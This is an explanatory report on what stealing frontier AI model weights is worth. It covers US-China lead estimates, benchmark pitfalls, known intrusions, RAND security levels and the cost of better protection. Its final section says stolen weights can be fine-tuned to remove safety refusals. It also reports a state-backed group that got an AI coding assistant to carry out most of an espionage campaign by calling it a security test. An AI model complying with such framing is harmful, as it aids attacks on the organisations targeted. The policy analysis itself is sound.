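# What stealing a frontier AI model is worth to a state or a company

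## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how far ahead are the leaders?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) system at least as capable as the best others of its time. In late 2026 the best-known examples come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai some months behind. Such a model is very expensive to build, but copying it costs very little. A thief who copies one saves the time needed to build something as good, so estimating what the theft is worth starts with what there is to take and how far behind the thief already was.

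### How a model is made

Making a model takes computing power, data and a method. The developer starts with a huge set of nearly random numbers that determine how the system turns an input into an output. The system then goes through enormous quantities of text, repeatedly predicting the next piece. After each prediction, a program measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. With enough repetition, the system produces fluent and often correct text. The developer then trains it further on smaller amounts of more carefully prepared material, such as worked examples, people's ratings of competing answers, and practice tasks that a computer can grade. The finished numbers are called the model weights.

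Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Epoch's more speculative estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26, about 85 times as much. The developer also pays for researchers and for the experiments that failed before the final run.

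All of that spending goes into finding the right values for the model's weights, which the developer then stores in a file. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An ordinary hard drive can hold that much, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about three and a half hours. A copy works as well as the original, which the owner still has, so nothing is visibly missing.

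The same report gives a recommended setup of 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3 to users. So although copying the model is cheap, a thief would still need substantial hardware to run it.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter aicentral, the downloader gets a finished product that runs on private machines and responds well to further training, but not the data, code or methods that produced it. A thief who takes only the weights of a secret model is in much the same position.

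### The four targets

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026), Helen Toner divided the secrets a thief might want from an AI developer into the model itself and its three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

Toner calls the models the companies' "crown jewels". She says the weights file for today's leading models is several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out "non-trivial but possible". A thief who gets the file has the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can modify the model and build on it. For these reasons, most people in the field consider frontier model weights the first thing to protect.

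Algorithmic secrets, or training methods, are the unpublished techniques and know-how behind a model. Toner includes the model's design, the sequence of training steps, practical tricks and ideas for new research. A secret may fit in one sentence of an internal message, and researchers carry many of them in their heads when they change employers. This makes them harder to guard than the weights, which are large enough that security staff can watch for a terabyte of data leaving the building.

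Training data is bulky and varied. Toner lists collections of several trillion words from the internet and elsewhere, examples that people wrote for particular uses, rankings of AI answers, and text generated by other AI models. She treats distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly as a way to get training data, because a developer who queries a rival's model at scale can recreate part of the rival's training data, though not the model itself.

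Hardware secrets are mostly chip designs. Toner thinks these are of limited use to a thief who cannot get the chips manufactured, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the overwhelming majority of the leading-edge factories able to make them. Stolen weights, by contrast, are useful to anyone with enough chips.

Toner also warned the senators against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft alone, and described Chinese AI scientists and engineers as innovative. Because a thief would have kept improving anyway, the value of a theft should be measured against where the thief would have been some months later without it.

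### A lead is a length of time

A developer's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. That lead is a first estimate of how much time a follower would gain by stealing the leader's weights. A company six months behind would gain six months and a company one month behind would gain one month, less the time needed to get the model running. The gain could be larger if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research, and smaller if the thief lacks the chips to run it.

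The same stolen file is therefore worth different amounts to different thieves. A leading American company may gain very little by stealing from another. A Chinese developer would gain more because it is further behind. A government with almost no AI industry can already download the best open-weight model (one whose weights are public), so its gain depends on how far ahead the best secret model is.

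The size of the lead also matters for policy. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

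Nobody can observe how long a follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so researchers measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This is a lag, and it equals the lead only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, illustrates the difference. It uses data from the research group METR, which rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured in human working time. The best closed models, whose weights are secret, managed tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did. Closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so their lead represented about 4.4 months of progress, which is the lag Mozilla published. But open models had been doubling every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would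 need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level.

The faster rate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, and Epoch AI's broader measurements show no sign of that. Epoch AI found an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in the first part of 2026.

### How researchers compute the gap

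Every estimate of how far ahead the leaders are needs a common scale of ability and a rule for converting differences on that scale into time. The scale comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

Averaging the percentages would treat an easy test and a hard one alike, so some evaluators borrow a method from school examinations. CAISI (2026) used it to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models. Its method treats each model as a student with a hidden ability θ and each task as an exam question with a hidden difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

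p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures. CAISI rescales the result so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, a gap that size means GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 percent of the time.

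To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 to the American model of equal ability, GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models over time, and those lines were roughly eight months apart.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka uses the simplest rule in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He takes an open model's score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the Kimi weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The gap grows by one day every day until the follower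 releases something better, and then it drops, so anyone who quotes it should give the date.

Epoch AI smooths out the jumps by repeating the calculation for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and taking the average. It allows for error in the scores by recalculating them from many random resamplings of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamplings. The average is four months under this generous test, and six months if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

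### The gaps in late 2026

Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, according to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was explaining why delaying the company's next training run by six weeks was a real sacrifice (Barkha Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, December 1, 2026). The ranking at the top also keeps changing. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A company in that group could steal a competitor's model and find that its own next release would have been better.

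The gap between the United States and China is larger and more disputed. Amodei put it at six to twelve months in the same post. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. CAISI's May estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 falls within both ranges. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one.

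Amodei is not neutral, because his company competes with the Chinese developers and he wants the American lead to be as large as possible. But Sacks, CAISI and Mowshowitz reached similar estimates by different methods, and CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

Some estimates of the gap are lower. Raschka's 93 days also measures China's lag, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a Chinese model. Axios cites Stanford University's AI Index Report for the view that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. The lowest estimate comes from Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea, as reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He found in October that the top Chinese models trailed by 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. He compared DeepSeek's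 V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, with Anthropic's best score of 83.4.

A 3 percent gap in points may not be a small gap in time, because points do not convert into time at any fixed rate. Even the percentage gap between the same two models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, differs between two indexes from Artificial Analysis. On the Progress Index, Kimi scores 337 and Claude 368, a gap of 8 percent. On the Intelligence Index, which uses a different mix of tests, they score 47 and 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, a gap of 28 percent.

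The gap between American and Chinese models could widen. In late November, Tom's Hardware expected Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September, citing tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation. That is a forecast, and the gap has often widened or narrowed quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released a batch of new models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted.

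The third comparison, between closed and open-weight models, overlaps heavily with the second because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. But some open models are American. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Researchers have measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models more often than any other gap, using both general indexes and tests of particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own results, including tests of hacking and of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from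 those with secret ones.

| What the test covers | Who measured it | When | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Progress Index | Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, many benchmarks | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Visual reasoning (furniture assembly) | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
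| Hacking | UK AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight benchmarks with secret questions | *How far behind are open models?* | undated | 8 to 10 months |

A hostile state might well steal a model for its hacking ability. UK AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had narrowed. Through most of 2025, open models trailed by six to ten months. By mid-2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models only four months older on short, specific tasks, and one less than seven months older on a simulated attack against a company network. Epoch AI's result for the successor model, GLM-5.3, is at the long end of that range, but it comes from different tests, so it is weak evidence that the gap has grown again.

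The lag in months understates the gap in hacking ability here. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. A follower four months behind the leader's February position may still have to make a jump of that size to catch up.

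Later tests of Kimi K3 give some idea of the size of that gap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into a full takeover of the program, and Kimi K3 managed none. The evaluators did not convert these results into a lead in months, which would be hard to do sensibly. A state that wants a hacking tool may care more about the difference between 20 and none than about when a model first scored 20.

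### Why benchmarks mislead

Public benchmarks usually make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. Developers can see the questions and tune their models to do well on similar ones, whether or not that helps elsewhere. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with American models about two months old. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them secret, and put the gap at eight months. Epoch AI says its own four-month estimate may be too low for the same reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

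A developer also chooses which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published with Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Benchmarks chosen by someone else might have given different results.

Some tests have also become too easy to show much difference between models. In CAISI's results for three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 scored between 96 and 97 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. On a secret test of moving programs from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The more weight an average gives to the mathematics tests, the smaller the gap between the two models will look.

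Errors can also make the follower look worse than it is. UK AISI did not tune its setup to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled halfway through a simulated attack lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. If the model lost track, a competent user who broke the task into pieces might get more out of it than the test did.

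On general indexes, which developers have the most opportunity to tune their models for, the leaders are mostly three to four and a half months ahead. On secret or specialised tests, the lead is mostly six to ten months. A thief would want the model for real work, which is more like the secret or specialised tests, so the longer figures are probably a better guide to how much time a theft would save. This suggests that the most often quoted figure, four months, is too low.

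### Models the public has not seen

All of these measurements start from the day a model became available to outsiders, but developers have their models earlier. Axios reported that in June 2026 the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which already existed. PYMNTS reported in November that OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and Toner told the Senate that companies use some unreleased models for their own research. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later systems, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

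A thief who gets into a company's systems can take its newest model even if it hasn't been released, so the time a company holds a model before release adds to what the thief gains. If the leader holds a model for 60 days and the follower releases its own as soon as it is ready, a 93-day gap between their public releases means the leader is 153 days ahead. If the follower also holds models back, the leader's actual lead is the public gap plus its own delay minus the follower's.

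The leaders' true lead is probably longer than the public one. Epoch AI lists safety, commercial and competitive reasons for leading companies to keep their best models private, while a follower has less to hide and more to gain from the attention that a strong release brings. However, neither Epoch AI nor Raschka estimates how long models are held back, and outsiders have no good way to find out. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private, and that it would be "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume otherwise. If he is right, the true gap could even be shorter than the public one, and a theft would be worth less.

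## Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No theft of a closed frontier model is publicly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by a panel of experts from many countries, states that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft".

No confirmed case has come out since then. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times published an article on how well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights, drawing on security assessments and former American officials. The article would probably have mentioned a known theft, but the Israeli news site Ynet noted that it gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. At the end of November, according to Mathur, Dario Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's latest protective measures.

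Model weights have also leaked without anyone breaking in. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of the French company's customers had leaked an older model in January 2024. None of these was a frontier model, and in both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders.

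### What thieves have taken

The best-known intrusion at a leading AI developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024 in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

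OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep out China and other adversaries. OpenAI disagreed with his account of its security.

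OpenAI has since tightened its rules, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report summarised by the Ukrainian news site Babel. Employees working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI moved much of its technology onto computers with no internet connection and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. It sped up this work after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that OpenAI said was built partly by distillation.

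The clearest case of theft for China's benefit happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal account over about a year from May 2022. The files described the chips, machines and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. While still at Google, Ding was setting up an AI company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice.

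The verdict does not show how much time the files would have saved anyone. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant to benefit China, but not that anyone there had used the material. He also took mostly hardware secrets, the kind Toner thinks are of little use to a thief.

A break-in at a supplier can expose several competing developers at once. Mercor, an American start-up, hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training material for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. After hackers got into its systems in spring 2026, Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to Wired. This material shows what a developer has chosen to teach its models and how it judges their answers.

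Two more cases came to light in October 2026. On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have picked up plans and training methods discussed in meetings there.

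In the other case, the intruders were researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, which said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for outside security testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

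The weights do not seem to have been stolen in any of these cases. That is mildly reassuring, because it fits with companies guarding weights much more closely than their email and messaging. The cases are less reassuring about the secrecy of training methods. The hacker in 2023 got that sort of information without accessing a model, and companies regularly accuse departing employees of taking such secrets to competitors.

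### RAND's five security levels

As far as anyone has established, none of the known intruders had the resources of a major intelligence agency. To judge whether a company could protect its weights from such an agency, most people in the field use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the US military. The scale, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money available for a single operation. A company reaches a given security level when its defences would probably stop attackers of the corresponding class and every class below it.

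| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
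| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets exclude the equipment and access an agency has already built up, which for the strongest states is a great deal.

A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 must withstand attackers with ten times the budget, and moving from SL4 to SL5 multiplies that budget by another hundred. If a model cost $200 million to develop, stealing it for $10 million would cost 5 percent as much, so the expense alone would not deter a state. At SL5, a state that had to spend $1 billion over several years to steal one model might do better to train its own, unless it could keep its access and take each new model as it appeared.

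### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers SL3 itself well short of what would stop a state like China. The Free Press Journal quotes her in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

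Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to the exact rating, since an outsider can easily miss a defence or a hole. OpenAI said that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the Greek outlet Proto Thema.

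But Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, as Faisal notes. This is better evidence than an anonymous rating because the people who wrote the report can see the company's systems. Anthropic added that no other leading developer meets the necessary standard either, but it is in a worse position to know that and has an obvious interest in saying so.

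SL3 includes stopping insiders. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned investors that people might seek jobs there under false identities to reach its secrets, and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list many hypothetical risks in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that either has happened.

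Chinese state hackers have broken into organisations larger and older than the AI companies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* lists Microsoft and the US State Department among the hackers' recent victims, and cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that China-related hacking activity rose by 150 percent in 2024. It would be surprising if AI companies, most of them little more than a decade old, had done much better against the same attackers.

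### Why the lack of known cases proves little

The owner of stolen weights still has the file, so it may never notice the theft. If it does notice, it may keep quiet, as OpenAI did after an intrusion in 2023. The public heard about that intrusion more than a year later, and only because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper.

Ding's case took even longer to come out. He began copying files in May 2022. Google discovered the copying only at the end of December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. The indictment became public in March 2024, 22 months after he started. Ding was one engineer working largely alone, and a state agency that copied a model in 2025 or 2026 would have hidden the theft better, so the public could easily not know about it yet.

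Known cases also come disproportionately from thieves who were careless or disclosed what they did. Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim, and researchers like Cathedral's publish their results. An intelligence agency gains most if nobody finds out, because a company that discovers the breach will close it and the agency will lose access to the next model.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that 20 percent of such thefts would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only to about 26 percent. If 80 percent of thefts would be public by now, it should fall to about 8 percent. The 30 percent is invented, but people disagree mostly about the share of thefts that would be public, and the Ding and OpenAI cases suggest that this share is low for a skilled attacker and a recent theft.

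Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government on AI risks, judged in April 2025 that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets of American AI companies, including model weights. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites this judgement and adds that Gladstone had unusually good access to insiders. But this is an opinion about what Chinese agencies can do, and it does not identify a stolen model.

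Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, and resigned in September 2026 over what he called the companies' irresponsible race to superintelligence (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). He says he is 90 percent certain that there are spies inside the labs. This is his opinion. A researcher in his position would have seen how colleagues handle secrets, but would not normally see the evidence that investigators collect about suspected spies. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone has stolen a model, since most employees cannot copy the weights.

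In autumn 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district covers part of Silicon Valley, wrote letters about the security of AI companies. He cannot compel answers on his own, but congressional committees can, and Democrats will control the House and its committees from January 2027. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

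There is some evidence that Chinese companies have not profited from a large theft. A company running a stolen copy of the best American model would have a product as good as that model, but Chinese models still trail. Kimi K3 did so badly on the browser flaws in the British and American hacking tests that Moonshot was evidently not selling a copy of one of the best American models. An intelligence agency could still be holding a stolen model for its own use, and benchmarks of commercial products would not reveal that.

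### What better protection costs

Companies could protect their weights better, but Rosen says they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures make it harder for researchers to share ideas and run experiments quickly.

Anthropic has given the best available figures for the time and staff that protecting a model takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some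 senior team leaders. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur. It plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its training methods.

The six-week delay was to the model's training and related to theft, though CyberScoop described it as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models, but because its filters against misuse were not good enough yet.

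Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check the dates, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It also notes that the announcement came eleven days after the company's shares started trading. But the article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic's listing documents, filed in October, already described a delay of "more than a month" to strengthen protection against weight theft, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the same passage, along with a warning that safety measures may slow the company's progress compared with competitors.

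Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the American lead over China if Amodei's range of six to twelve months is right, and 45 percent of Raschka's 93 days. It could be half or more of the lead over another leading American company.

Whether the delay is worth it for the lead over China depends on how much safer it makes the weights. Say that a thief who steals the model wipes out a lead of L months, and that the delay lowers the chance of a theft by an amount p. The delay then protects more of the lead than it uses up if

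p × L > 1.4

To justify a six-week delay, the extra security has to cut the chance of theft by at least 23 percentage points if the lead is six months, and by about 12 if it is twelve months. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks' work if it protects only one model. But restricted clusters will also protect later models, and if they protect two models equally well with no further delay, the required cut halves.

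The true cost could be higher or lower than this figure. Some of the six weeks went to alignment, so security alone accounts for less than the full amount. But the figure leaves out the hundred or so people who would otherwise have been improving the models, and the everyday friction of working in a restricted cluster.

A delay may also shrink the American lead over China less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely. If so, part of their speed comes from learning from American releases, and delaying those releases would slow them down too.

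There is no such relief against American competitors, which mostly do their own research. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. The delay also gave thieves four months in which to steal a model the public did not yet have.

A company that spends six weeks on security loses ground mainly to other American companies, while much of the benefit goes to the United States as a whole. A thief can also choose the easiest target. OpenAI and Anthropic are usually a few months apart and have roughly the same reported rating, so a Chinese agency that failed to get into one could try the other and lose little. Anthropic's delay would protect far more of the American lead if the other leading companies did the same work. Anne Neuberger,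 a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more about security and should be "required to".

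## What can a thief do with a stolen model, and for how long?

A state agency that stole a model from an AI company would have a file of several terabytes. The agency could run, alter and copy the model as often as it liked. It would still need chips to run the model, and it would have learned little about how to build the next one.

### What the thief gets

The thief gets a finished model without paying to train it or spending months on failed experiments. For a thief trying to catch up, the time saved matters more than the money.

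A paying customer can use most frontier models too, but services such as ChatGPT and Claude run on machines the developer controls, so the developer can see what customers ask for and close their accounts. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers got Anthropic's coding assistant to help them spy on about thirty organisations by telling it that it was doing a security test. The assistant did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If the hackers had been running a stolen copy on their own computers, Anthropic could not have seen their requests.

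A thief can also keep using a stolen copy if the owner or the owner's government later cuts off access to the model, because neither can switch the copy off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

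Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. Someone who has the weights can undo this with a little more training on examples in which the model complies. Dave Banerjee's short list of motives for theft, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, names mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses of a model altered this way. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of when developers should publish their weights, Commey (2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards. That assumption is safe, because researchers have repeatedly removed them from open-weight models.

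The British and American hacking tests of Kimi K3 give an idea of what a thief could do with a stolen model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the evaluators ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off. Those models' results are therefore closer to what a thief could do with the weights than to what a customer could do through the developer's service.

The thief can also use the stolen model to train a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The Cipher Brief calls this "take and transfer" and describes it as a way for Chinese developers to get around American limits on chip exports. DeepSeek has transferred reasoning abilities from its large R1 model to smaller models. The smaller model is usually less capable, so this only partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

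### What the thief does not get

Banerjee argues that the weights reveal a model's architecture, or internal design, and not much else. For example, Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as Kimi K2 did, and credits a new architecture together with better training and data recipes (Kimi, 2026). Someone with only the weights could work out most of the architecture, but would not learn what data Moonshot used, in what order it trained the model, or how it kept the different parts of such a large model working evenly during training.

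The weights could, however, contain some of the developer's secrets if the developer trained the model on internal documents or the model kept learning while in use. Banerjee notes that a thief could extract these secrets by asking the model. A reader replied to his post that current frontier models do not reveal the methods behind them, and doubted that those methods are in the training data. The reader is probably right about most models sold to the public, but a model trained to help a company's own researchers might contain many more of its secrets.

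Banerjee adds that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the training methods too. Theft of the weights alone may therefore be fairly unusual, but it is still useful to ask what they are worth by themselves.

The thief also lacks the owner's instructions for running the model, and without them the model may work poorly. Moonshot warns that the quality of Kimi K3's answers may become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, the setup guide from a widely used open-source program for running models, notes that on AMD chips two settings can conflict and corrupt the output without any error message. A thief would have to discover such problems by trial and error.

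Getting a stolen model running would probably take weeks rather than months. AMD had Kimi K3 running on its chips on July 27, 2026, the date by which Moonshot had promised to publish the weights, and the cloud company Hyperstack had it running on older Nvidia chips a day later. Both had Moonshot's documentation, which a thief might not have, but a state agency could assign plenty of good engineers to the job.

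The thief doesn't get the owner's staff. The owner's researchers keep improving their model, while the stolen copy stays the same unless the thief's own people can improve it.

### Ord's argument about running costs

Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, uses compute every time. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that stolen weights would be worth less if developers shifted compute from training to inference.

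Ord was writing soon after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. More reasoning gives better answers on many tasks. He cites research suggesting that using ten times as much compute on an answer often helps about as much as using three to ten times as much compute in the main stage of training.

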